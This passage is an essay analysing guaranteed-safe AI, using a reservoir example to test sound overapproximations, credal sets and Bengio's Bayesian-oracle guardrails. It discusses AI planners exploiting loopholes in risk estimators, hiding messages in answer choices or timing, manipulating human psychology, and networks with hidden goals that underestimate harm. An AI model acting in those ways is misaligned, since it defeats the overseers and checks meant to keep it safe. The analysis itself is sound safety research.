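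Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with around a million users, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the guaranteed-safe approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people work out directly which threats worry them and why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

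Moving a problem can still be worthwhile if it becomes easier to check. In the distributed systems, the proofs moved the likely errors from a complicated protocol to a few hundred lines of ordinary code, where fairly simple tests could find most of them. At the reservoir, the proof moves the problem from the behaviour of an AI system that nobody understands to the number 8, which a hydrologist can dispute. The objection is strongest when the world model is no easier to check than the AI system was, as could easily be true of a model with a billion machine-written lines.

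Even then, explicit assumptions would be useful. A proof assistant such as Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. With a similar tool, an auditor could learn that the certificate for a level of 92 depends on only a few of the model's billion lines, including the limit on inflow. She could then read those lines and ignore the rest. This seems to be the best argument for stating assumptions in a model that is too large to read, because nobody would have to understand the whole model.

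Listing the assumptions a proof relies on works less well for ambitious certificates. A proof that a new drug is safe might rely on millions of lines about the human body, and a list of those would be unreadable too. The list also wouldn't reveal what the modeller forgot. For example, a rule that inflow equals rain plus the power station's releases implies that nothing else adds water, but there is no separate line ruling out snow, so the auditor still has to think of snow herself.

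Explicit assumptions are also useful after an accident. Once the reservoir has overflowed, investigators can trace the certificate back to the limit of 8 and replace it with 12, so that every later certificate accounts for snowmelt. The security researchers corrected their models in the same way, by adding the dishonest user or the repeated packet number. If the mistake had been in a neural network's weights, investigators could retrain the network, but it would be harder to tell whether the error was gone. The security researchers could fix their models because people can still repair a protocol after it breaks. Proponents want guaranteed-safe AI partly to prevent catastrophes after which people might not have that chance.

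Stating an assumption helps prevent an accident only if somebody notices the assumption and doubts it. Needham and Schroeder, for example, stated their assumptions about the intruder in ordinary English at the start of their classic paper on the Needham–Schroeder protocol. The readers were experts whose job was to find weaknesses in protocols, yet Paulson comments that "almost nobody seems to have noticed".

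## Do conservative bounds protect against errors nobody has found?

Overestimating the maximum inflow wastes storage but does not cause a flood, and proponents' main reply to critics relies on errors of this kind being safe. Ammann gives the fullest version in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees apply to a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. But she argues that an inexact model can still support a guarantee, as long as its only errors are to include possibilities that can't occur.

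Her example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50. This is a poor forecast, because the temperature could be 12 or 49. But if the temperature does stay below 50, the prediction is correct, and an engineer whose equipment fails at 60 doesn't need a more precise one.

The same reasoning handles some measurement errors. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a guarantee about the world would need detailed and complete data on its initial state. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need this. Suppose the reservoir's gauge can be wrong by up to 5 units. A cautious model treats a reading of 83 as any level from 78 to 88, and since 88 + 12 = 100, it can certify that reading even if snowmelt brings 12 units. This works without anyone knowing the actual level, as long as someone knows that the gauge is never off by more than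 5 units.

### Sound overapproximation

A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. One state of such a model usually describes many real states. For example, "level at most 90" describes every real situation in which the water stands at 90 or lower, whatever the weather is like. The model is sound if it meets this condition:

*Whenever a model state describes the real state, then for every state that can really come next, the model allows some next state that describes it.*

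If a model state m describes the real state s, and an action a can take s to s′, then the model must allow a to take m to some m′ that describes s′.

If the model's starting state describes the real one, the condition ensures that they still match after each hour, so every real course of events has a counterpart in the model. A verifier that has checked all the model's courses of events has therefore checked the one that will really happen, without knowing which one it is. A model state can also count as acceptable only if every real state it describes is acceptable, because otherwise the check could miss harm.

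With inflow limited to 8 units an hour, the model goes from "at most 90" to "at most 98". If the water is at 90 and 12 units arrive, the level rises to 102, which is outside every state the model allows. After a single hour like this, the model no longer matches the real water level, and the certificate doesn't apply to anything that happens afterwards.

A simplified model isn't automatically sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, and the developers used a learned simplification with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this was good enough to beat most people, but it has no certified limit on its error. The ball could leave the real bat at an angle that the model never predicts. Engineers could make the model sound by allowing every angle within, say,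 5 degrees of the prediction, but only if the real angle always falls within that range.

### What a wide bound costs

A modeller who is unsure of a limit can raise it. The reservoir shows what she gives up.

| Limit on hourly inflow in the model | Highest level that gets a certificate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 92 (unsafe, because the river can bring 12) |
| 12 | 88 |
| 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 (an empty reservoir) |
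| More than 100 | None |

Suppose the modeller has never thought about snow but distrusts her records, so she sets the limit at 60. The town is then safe from snowmelt, even though she never found the error. In this sense conservative bounds can do what proponents want. But the town loses 48 units of storage, because the highest level drops from 88 to 40.

A limit above 100 is a *vacuous bound*, meaning it is true but too wide to certify any useful action. Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the use as well as the river, since a limit of 100 would be workable for a reservoir that could hold 1,000 units.

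Bounds also tend to widen over time. If the gates take three hours to respond instead of one, a model that allows 12 units in any hour has to allow 36, so the highest certified level falls to 64. With a delay of eight hours it falls to 4, and with nine hours no level can be certified. Because the snow runs out, the real river might never bring more than 40 units in nine hours, in which case a level of 60 would be safe. But the model doesn't track how much snow is left, so it allows the worst hour to repeat. The modeller could recover most of the storage by adding a limit of 40 units for any nine-hour period, but that would be a new claim about the river that someone would have to check.

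The bounds widen much faster when each step multiplies the uncertainty. Suppose an epidemic model allows each day's cases to be anywhere from 1 to 1.2 times the previous day's. If there are 100 cases on the first day, the model allows anywhere from 100 to about 23,700 cases 30 days later.

Ammann proposes verifying shorter periods. Developers could let the AI system run for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Each new certificate can start from a new measurement, so the ranges don't keep growing. This suits the reservoir, where a backup controller can undo an hour of mistakes. It helps much less with a drug that causes harm after ten years, or with particles that nobody can remove from the upper atmosphere.

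### Credal sets

Worst cases also add up when many quantities are uncertain. Suppose ten uncertainties could each raise or lower the reservoir's level by up to 10 units. A model that lets all ten go wrong together must allow for a rise of 100 units, so no level above zero can be certified. If the ten were independent, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, their total would exceed 55 about once in a thousand times. An operator who accepted that risk could fill the reservoir to 45. Probabilities can therefore make a vacuous bound useful, but the useful bound here depends on independence, and a false assumption of independence is one of the errors that can cause a flood.

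The formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI uses sets of probability distributions, which let a model use probabilities only where people know them. Such a set is called a *credal set*. davidad describes it as an extension of ordinary probability with the advantages of calculating with ranges. He adds that researchers have rediscovered it many times, under names such as imprecise probability and robust Bayes.

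To get a guarantee from a credal set C, the verifier uses the highest probability of harm that any distribution p in the set gives:

P_worst(harm) = max p(harm), taken over every p in C

Credal sets are usually *convex*, meaning that a set containing two distributions also contains every weighted average of them. These averages can't make the worst case any worse, because the average of two probabilities is never higher than the larger one. A verifier therefore often needs to check only the corners of the set.

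A credal set could have avoided the false assumption that heavy rain and rapid melting are independent. A careful modeller states only that each happens on 1 per cent of days and makes no claim about how often they coincide. The chance of both could then be anything from zero, if they never coincide, to 1 per cent, if they always do. The verifier uses 1 per cent, which covers the real figure of one day in 200 even if the modeller does not know that warm rain melts snow.

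The drawback is that her worst case is twice the true rate. If the specification allowed both events to happen together on at most one day in 150, the real river would meet this limit, but nobody could prove it from her model.

Credal sets can also record how quantities depend on each other, which separate ranges can't. Suppose the pond at the upstream power station and the reservoir hold 90 units of water between them, with 0 to 10 of them in the pond. If the model records only a range for each, it allows both 10 units in the pond and 90 in the reservoir, 10 more than exist. When the pond empties into the reservoir, the model then has to allow a reservoir level of 100 instead of 90. A credal set that records the total avoids this error.

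In davidad's plan, a verified simulator would use the set to produce what he calls "pessimized rollouts". It would search for ways a proposed policy could go wrong within everything the model allows, and the AI system would learn from those cases.

### Is reality inside the set?

The proponents' reply depends on three premises. I take it for granted here that the specification describes safety correctly.

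1. *Transfer.* If the model allows everything that can really happen, any output with a certificate is safe in the world.
2. *Coverage.* The model does allow everything that can really happen.
3. *Usefulness.* The model still certifies outputs worth having.

The transfer premise is a theorem. Usefulness is easy to test, because developers can submit plans and count how many get certificates. Coverage is the decisive premise, and an exact model needs it too. Wider bounds make coverage more likely to hold, but no calculation inside the model can show that it does.

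People would also notice an overly cautious bound much sooner than an unsafe one. If the limit on inflow is too high, the reservoir's owners lose water and money every day, and they can point to thirty years of records in which inflow never came near 60. If it is too low, everything seems to work until the flood. There will probably be constant pressure to tighten the bounds and very little to widen them.

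Widening the range of a known variable also doesn't add a missing variable to the model. The reservoir's model assumes that the gates open within an hour of the order. Suppose ice jams them shut for a whole day while the river brings in its ordinary 2 units an hour, or 48 in total. A reservoir at 88 would reach 136. Raising the limit on inflow to 30 would lower the starting level to 70, but the water would still reach 118. Only a limit of at least 48 would keep the level within 100, and that would be luck, because the modeller would have left the spare room for heavy inflow rather than jammed gates.

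Someone has to have thought of an effect, or at least of something that contains it, before anyone can give it a generous range.

### When coverage is easier to check than the whole model

It can be much easier to confirm that a bound is high enough than to understand everything that contributes to the quantity it limits. Suppose all the water from the hills reaches the reservoir through a gorge that can't carry more than 30 units an hour. An inflow limit of 30 certifies levels up to 70. The limit applies to rain, snow, releases from the power station and the collapse of an ice dam upstream, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The hydrologist could approve or reject it by checking the size of the gorge and whether water has any other way in, without reading a billion lines about the weather.

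A modeller could instead add up the causes she knows about, with 8 units for rain, 4 for snow and 3 for the power station. The resulting limit of 15 certifies levels up to 85, but it doesn't cover an ice dam. The less detailed model is safer here, but it gives up 15 units of storage to protect against causes nobody has listed.

Modellers can also set no limits on an outcome under conditions they know little about. For example, the model might allow for any inflow after a week of hard frost. No level would get a certificate in such weather, so the backup controller would take over and open the gates. The modeller needs only to suspect that her records contain little about hard frosts, but she must still suspect that frost matters.

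These methods work when every route to harm passes through something that people understand and can measure. Otherwise, conservatism may achieve very little. One commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of an AI that writes code and might exploit security flaws nobody else knows about. If the world model can't distinguish harmful code from safe code, it has to allow for harm from both, and nobody can run any code. The commenter thought the model would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI to tell them apart.

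Another commenter replied that people can be nearly certain of part of a description even when every complete description is very unlikely. If someone picks a building on earth at random, the chance that it has any particular floor plan may be less than one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door and a roof. A proof may need only facts like these.

I think both commenters are right about different cases. A limit on inflow holds across an enormous number of possible storms, but a few characters out of millions can determine whether a program contains a hidden attack. Engineers can sometimes create a limit themselves, for instance by running the code on an isolated computer. But then the code can't do anything useful outside that computer unless people let something out.

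### Ruling out a viral infection

Ammann's most ambitious example of a bottleneck is the surface of a human cell. Dickson had argued that nobody can expect guarantees about dangerous DNA, because predicting how virulent a virus is would mean simulating an entire human body at the level of molecules. Ammann agrees that this would be necessary to predict exactly how many times a particular person will cough. To guarantee that a virus will *not* infect people, she proposes a much smaller calculation:

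1. List every protein that the virus's genes code for.
2. List every protein on the outer membrane of human cells.
3. For each pair, model how the two interact within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius.
4. If no viral protein can bring about entry into a cell, conclude that the virus can't infect a human.

If a virus coded for 10 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, for example, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. Checking them would involve a lot of difficult chemistry, but far less work than simulating a body.

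The check overapproximates infection by treating any virus that can enter a cell as dangerous. It ignores everything that happens after entry, even though the virus might fail to multiply or the immune system might destroy it. People can therefore trust a negative result without understanding the immune system.

The check would therefore block some useful products, including, Ammann says, some gene therapies, many of which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells. A related screen for DNA that codes for proteins likely to bind to human cells would also catch many drugs. She therefore suggests preparing antibodies to neutralise each suspicious protein, and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein. Hospitals would need to be able to produce the antibodies, and a monitoring system would test environmental samples for the threats. She offers this as an illustration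 and says it is beyond current capabilities.

The check might still miss something that matters. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell's surface, so a model that included only the proteins themselves could show no way for influenza to enter. HIV normally needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, and a check of one pair at a time might miss the combination. Allowing a wider range of binding strengths wouldn't help in either case, because it only varies numbers already in the model.

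Biologists could catch these omissions by running the check on viruses known to infect people. If influenza came out as harmless, they would look for the reason and add the sugars to the model. This is a good test, though it wouldn't be available for an economy or a new kind of particle in the atmosphere. But it can reveal only routes of infection that some known virus already uses.

Other harms fall outside the guarantee. A sequence might code for a toxin, or belong to a bacterium that makes people ill without entering their cells, or to a pathogen that infects wheat. A virus that can't enter human cells today might also mutate until it can. In all these cases, the statement "this virus, as made, can't enter a human cell" could be true and properly proved, but that wouldn't prove the DNA is safe.

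Hatfield-Dodds is much more pessimistic about such guarantees. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated, and that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He cites recently discovered genetic material in the gut that assembles itself into shapes and whose function nobody really knows. The example supports the worry about coverage, since a list of the parts of human biology can't include parts biologists haven't discovered.

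Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's post that he and Tegmark had never proposed judging automatically which sequences are safe. They assumed that something like a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and that the machine would provably make nothing else. Such a list is conservative in a way that wide ranges are not, because it forbids anything nobody has thought about. But it also forbids every new drug until the board has examined it, and the board must judge the drug without a proof.

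### People as sets of possible behaviours

Bounds can also replace predictions of what people will do. If the reservoir's human operator can open the gates, close them or leave them alone, the model can allow all three at every moment without assigning them probabilities. A certificate then has to hold whichever the operator chooses. But if the model allows everything a person could physically do, including blowing up the dam, nothing can be certified. So the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, and each exclusion is a claim about people that could be false.

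Crowds are sometimes easier to predict than individuals. Suppose a million households each have a 10 per cent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. If they decide independently, the number of kettles will almost certainly be within 1,500 of 100,000. But if they are all watching the same football match, the number at half-time can be far outside that range. Ammann accepts that guaranteed-safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on what individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes the details unimportant.

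She also says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that ruled out exploiting it.

Another commenter suggested an answer based on Ammann's own defence against hidden messages. Her defence requires a proof that the AI system's solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The system can then only give that solution or withhold it, so it can use its choice to convey at most one bit of information. If requiring a unique solution is too strict, developers can instead limit the number of solutions the system chooses from. A free choice among 1,024 designs, for instance, conveys 10 bits.

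The commenter's bound on psychology is that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than N bits, so they must stop using the AI system after N one-bit answers. This is a real overapproximation, because it allows for the most harmful message that would fit into N bits and doesn't try to predict anyone's reaction. The same commenter listed several difficulties:

- The time or energy that an answer takes can convey information too. If people could distinguish 1,024 different delays, each answer would carry another 10 bits.
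- Nobody knows a safe value of N, and 1,000 bits in a minute may be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year.
- Drugs and diseases also affect people's minds, so the physical effects of the AI system's plans would need separate proofs.

The coverage premise is now one short claim, that no message under N bits can do serious harm. It is easy to read, but I don't see how anyone would establish it, since a false one-bit answer to "Is that a missile?" could start a war.

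The bound may also permit very little useful work. One critic asked what share of economically valuable tasks could meet the uniqueness condition. Most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions. Developers could ask for the cheapest safe bridge instead of any safe bridge, but they would then have to prove that no cheaper safe bridge exists, which may be much harder than proving that the bridge will stand.

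### Tight enough and broad enough

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann that it is "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be both feasible and non-vacuous. That is too strong as a statement about all systems, because the gorge gives a sound and useful bound on the reservoir. The objection is more plausible for systems without bottlenecks, and Ammann says that the systems whose formally verified properties people rely on today are simpler than those she wants to reach.

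A comment under davidad's 2022 post summarises what proponents would need to achieve, explicitly without defending the plan. People would build a detailed model of the world and interpret it as a convex set of models that "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". The set has to be broad enough that, for any harmful plan an AI system might try to slip past the verifier, at least one model in it shows the harm. It also has to be tight enough that some useful plans are safe in every model. Probabilities help keep the set tight. For example, physics doesn't strictly rule out all the air in a room gathering in one corner, so a model without probabilities would have to guard against it.

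On one reading, this requires less than coverage, because a set of models could block every harmful plan even if none of the models were right. At the reservoir, a model with the wrong explanation for an inflow of 12 would block a level of 92 just as well as a model with the right one. But for every harmful plan the AI system might find, at least one model has to predict the harm, and a capable system would be searching for a plan whose harm none of them predicts. The commenter made the same point, writing that whatever finds the plan would be putting adversarial pressure on the theorem.

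The same commenter told davidad that if such sets can exist, a much smaller example should also work, perhaps even a toy problem where it is easy to see that only mild, safe policies pass. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. Another comment, under Kolly and Segerie's post, credited him with basing the plan on narrow, testable technical claims. A later review in the comments on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* called the lack of prototypes concerning and wished for something like an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", presumably a small video game with this kind of world model.

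By early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds was calling the whole approach vaporware, though he said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. Someone else in the thread thought this was unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, and ARIA and others were funding projects that should test the approach. No public demonstration of a broad, useful and sound set seems to have appeared since.

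A convincing experiment would have to test coverage as well as usefulness. One group could build a simulated world with a secret mechanism, such as the ice dam, and a second group could write conservative bounds for that world without knowing about the mechanism. An AI system would then look for the most profitable plans that got certificates, and the first group would count how many ended in a flood.

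## Can weighing many machine-made theories bound the risk?

With a conservative bound, a far-fetched possibility can block an action as easily as a likely one. Yoshua Bengio has worked on a version of guaranteed-safe AI that weighs the possibilities. A machine generates many theories of the world, gives each a probability based on the data, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a risk of harm. The guarantee depends on the procedure that weighs the theories, so nobody has to audit one enormous model.

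Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong because the member who is right may be outvoted. The true risk can't be higher than the highest estimate of harm any member gives, so the committee can act on that estimate instead. Real theories are not equally plausible, so the paper's rules also take their weights into account.

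### Three theories of the river

Suppose the machine has three theories of how much water will flow into the reservoir during an hour of warm spring weather. It gives a weight of 0.90 to the theory that predicts 8 units, 0.09 to the one that predicts 12, and 0.01 to the one that predicts 60.

At a level of 92, the 8-unit theory predicts that the water will just stay within the limit of 100, but the other two predict an overflow, so the average risk of overflow is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. An operator who accepted that risk would fill the reservoir to 92.

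A more cautious operator could consider every theory with a weight of at least 0.05. She would reject 92, because the 12-unit theory predicts an overflow, and accept 88. But she would ignore the 60-unit theory, which predicts that a reservoir at 88 will reach 148.

The rule in the paper is slightly different. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, with weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, and uses a threshold α between 0 and 1. It keeps the nth theory if

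wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ)

For the 12-unit theory, 0.09 divided by 0.99 is about 0.091, which is above α = 0.05, so the rule keeps it. For the 60-unit theory the figure is 0.01, so the rule drops it. The cautious operator would do the same. The two rules differ when the weight is spread thinly. If 1,000 theories had a weight of 0.001 each, the operator would ignore all of them and could approve anything, while the paper's rule would keep 20.

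### Why the true theory keeps some weight

The guarantee depends on the rule keeping the true theory, which misleading data is unlikely to drive out. Suppose the true theory gives each spring an even chance of heavy snowmelt, while a rival theory predicts that heavy snowmelt never happens. Each spring without heavy snowmelt doubles the odds in the rival's favour. After ten such springs in a row, a true theory that started with half the weight would have only about 0.001 left. But under the true theory, the chance of such a run is only one in 1,024, and the first heavy snowmelt would eliminate the rival.

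In general, the more heavily data count against the true theory, the rarer such data must be. Bengio and colleagues prove this using 1 divided by the true theory's weight, which never rises on average as data come in. They compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had a better than one in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, people could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if that happened.

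So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its *prior weight*, the weight it had before the machine collected any data. If the prior weight is 0.3 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the weight never falls below 0.015, however much data the machine collects.

### The two bounds

The main theorem allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as river levels do. It has four assumptions, besides a mild technical condition on what can count as an observation:

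1. The theories form a finite or countable list. Each gives probabilities for the whole sequence of observations, and for harm after any action.
2. The data really come from one of the listed theories, which had a prior weight p greater than zero.
3. The machine knows the exact weight of every theory given the data.
4. The threshold α is less than δ × p.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for all actions:

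*The true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory that the rule keeps.*

Because the bound covers all actions, it still holds when a planner searches through a billion plans, unlike the result of a test on randomly chosen plans. It only requires that the true theory be among those the rule keeps.

The difficulty is the fourth assumption. The table shows what it means for the reservoir at 90 per cent confidence (δ = 0.1).

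| Threshold α | Theories the rule keeps | Highest level it accepts | Prior weight the true theory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8 | 92 | More than 1 (impossible) |
| 0.05 | 8 and 12 | 88 | More than 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 8, 12 and 60 | 40 | More than 0.1 |

So the theorem supports the sensible-looking choice of 88 only if the machine gave the true theory more than half the weight before seeing any data. If the machine starts with a million equally weighted theories, α must be below one in 10 million.

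The paper also gives a bound that doesn't require ranking the theories. It multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm, takes the highest result and divides it by δ × p, where p is the prior weight. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound for a level of 92 is 0.09 / 0.03 = 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The other main theorem is for *independent* data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. It also requires that no two theories give the same distribution over observations. The true theory's weight then approaches 1, and after some number of observations it is permanently the largest. From then on, the true risk is no higher than the risk under a single cautious theory, the one with the highest weight multiplied by probability of harm.

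This theorem needs no threshold, but it doesn't give the number of observations required. The rule can also be very strict. At a level of 88, only the 60-unit theory predicts any harm, so the machine selects it despite its weight of 0.01 and rejects that level. With too few observations, the rule can even become more permissive when one theory becomes more pessimistic. If the 8-unit theory gave a 2 per cent chance of overflow at 88, its score would be 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The machine would then select it over the 60-unit theory and estimate the risk at only 2 per cent.

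### Scientist AI and LawZero

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and twelve colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without goals of its own. One intended use is to help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

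Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Bengio told reporters that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI agent it monitors. He hopes a demonstration will persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the scale of training this requires. Such a guardrail would presumably be too complicated for people to audit by reading it, so confidence in it would depend largely on whether the inference procedure can be trusted.

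LawZero's fullest safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), describes a neural network that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish observed facts from things people have claimed, so that it learns to explain what people write without imitating them. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor.

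Unlike the cautious rule of 2024, this guardrail averages the risk over theories. At the reservoir, it would use the average risk of 0.10 at a level of 92. The 60-unit theory would always add a little to the estimate, but it could not block a plan by itself unless the guardrail's limit were very low.

The 2026 paper makes a theoretical argument and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In another experiment, listed on LawZero's research page, language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected when researchers had disturbed their internal values, often with perfect accuracy. That result is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test a bound on harm.

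### Is the truth among the theories?

Both the 2024 theorems and the 2026 argument require a correct theory to be among those the machine considers. Bengio and colleagues reply that their theories can use ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. Every theory also gets some prior weight.

This shows that the truth could be written down, but a working machine can only weigh the theories it generates. Ice dams are easy to describe in English, but if the machine never generates a theory that includes one, such theories get no weight in practice. Testers can check whether the machine gives significant weight to published theories, but they can't do the same for theories nobody has thought of.

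Even a theory the machine does consider may start with very little weight. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length. If each extra bit halved the weight, a true theory 125 characters (1,000 bits) longer than its simplest rival would start with a weight about 10³⁰¹ times smaller. To get a guarantee from the 2024 theorem, the rule would need a threshold at least that small, and it would then keep almost every theory the data had not conclusively ruled out. The theorem describes the worst case, though, and informative data would normally raise the true theory's weight a great deal.

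A theory close to the truth may be enough. If the data are independent and the true theory is missing, the weight concentrates on the theories statistically closest to it. But Bengio and colleagues give an example in which two theories are equally close and the weight never settles. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, but the machine has only two theories, one predicting that 70 per cent of years are wet and the other that 70 per cent are dry. The weight swings between them forever. Whenever there have been ten more dry years than wet ones, the odds favour the dry theory by about 4,800 to 1. A rule with α = 0.05 would then put the chance of a wet year at 30 per cent at most, although the true chance is 50 per cent.

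The closest theory overall may also be wrong about floods. Suppose one theory includes snowmelt but is slightly inaccurate about everyday flows. Another leaves out snow but gives 0.1 per cent more probability to what happens in each ordinary hour. After a year without heavy snowmelt, the odds will have shifted by a factor of about 6,300 towards the theory without snow. The 2024 theorem guarantees that an exactly true theory won't lose weight in this way, but the guarantee doesn't cover a good approximation.

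Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a complete theory may be unattainable. They suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, much as people cautiously consider what could go wrong before they take a risk. The machine could then evaluate an account of snowmelt without a perfect account of everything else. They left this as an open problem. Until it is solved, the problem of coverage remains, because a hydrologist would still have to judge whether the machine's theories include the ways her river could flood.

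### What counts as harm

In these theorems, harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory assigns it a probability. Developers don't need to write a formula for harm. If the meaning of "harm" is ambiguous, the machine can weigh several interpretations as it weighs other theories.

This offers some protection against faulty or manipulated sensors. Suppose two theories differ only in what they count as a flood. One counts water above 100 units, and the other counts a gauge reading above 100. As long as the gauge works, no observation can favour either theory, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a low enough threshold the rule will probably keep both. It would then block a plan that jams the gauge while the water rises, because the theory about real water predicts a flood.

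However, the protection is reliable only until the first failure. If the gauge jams and nobody notices, its false readings count as evidence for the theory about gauge readings and against the theory about real water.

In the 2026 design, people choose the harmful event and describe it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues say that choosing the right event is a very difficult question of values, and they do not try to settle it. They assume that, with enough data, the network will give a statement such as "the water is above 100" its ordinary meaning, because a wrong meaning should fit badly with all the related measurements, paraphrases and translations. They suggest testing whether the network's answers stay the same when someone rewords or translates a question. People would also have to check that the network is using the meaning they care about. The town cares about the water level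 at the dam, but a network that interpreted the statement as the average level across the lake could still pass every translation test.

### Replacing exact weights with a neural network

The 2024 theorems use exact weights, which nobody can calculate for a realistic number of theories. A neural network would have to estimate them, and small weights are especially hard to estimate. The machine would need to draw about 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of drawing a theory with a weight of one in 10,000 at least once. Bengio and colleagues say that finding all the theories their rule should keep is much harder than estimating the weights.

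An approximation also reintroduces errors for the planner to find. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

In reply, the 2026 paper proposes a training objective whose only perfect solution is the exact posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. With more computation, the network should get closer to it, and the guardrail can allow a safety margin for the remaining error. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network's answers to the questions people actually ask converge on the exact ones, and show that confident mistakes on those questions then become very rare. They acknowledge that a network with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare questions, and they leave adversarial questions for future work.

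Their main theorem concerns a different kind of error, in which the network develops a hidden goal and systematically underestimates harm. The chance that training produces such a dangerous network is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10 million.

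The argument for a small R is that serious harm would usually require many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 crucial messages to each. If 1 per cent of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. The real figure could be far higher, because a single fault could cause many of the mistakes.

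C should be small because training never rewards a network for bringing about harm. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer hidden goals than in systems that learn by pursuing outcomes. But Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but not establish it on their own.

The theorem also barely covers the reservoir, because it excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, and one such mistake about a level of 92 would be enough to cause a flood. It measures safety by the exact posterior, which may be wrong about the world, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards. Somebody would therefore still have to validate the network's estimates for the plans a particular planner proposes.

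### What the rule still allows

A low threshold makes the guarantee stronger, but it also lets stranger theories block useful actions. Suppose the operators have always kept the reservoir at about 80. One theory fits all their records but predicts that 60 units will pour in as soon as the level passes 85. The theory is absurd, but the operators can't refute it without raising the level above 85, and the rule forbids that as long as the theory is kept.

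Bengio and colleagues call for a way to limit such overcaution and suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. An experienced operator could take the level to 86, and the theory would lose its weight when no flood came. But the mentor would have to know that this was safe, so in such cases people would again be supplying knowledge that the machine lacks.

The 2024 paper tests its rules in a small game. On each turn, an AI agent chooses one of ten actions and receives a reward. The average reward for each action depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories, all with the same prior weight. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, an explosion ends the game. Otherwise the game lasts up to 25 turns. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, at several limits on the acceptable risk per action.

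With α close to 0, the main rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and the games often ended in explosions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. Since the true theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001. The intermediate values were presumably well above that, so the rule probably had no guarantee at the settings where it was most useful.

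Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10 per cent risk per action. If every action carried that risk, 93 per cent of 25-turn games would end in an explosion.

At the larger values of α, the rule's estimate of harm was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed, mostly because of its estimates for the safer actions. When an action had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the rule usually underestimated the danger at these values of α.

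## Can the model be corrected while the system is in use?

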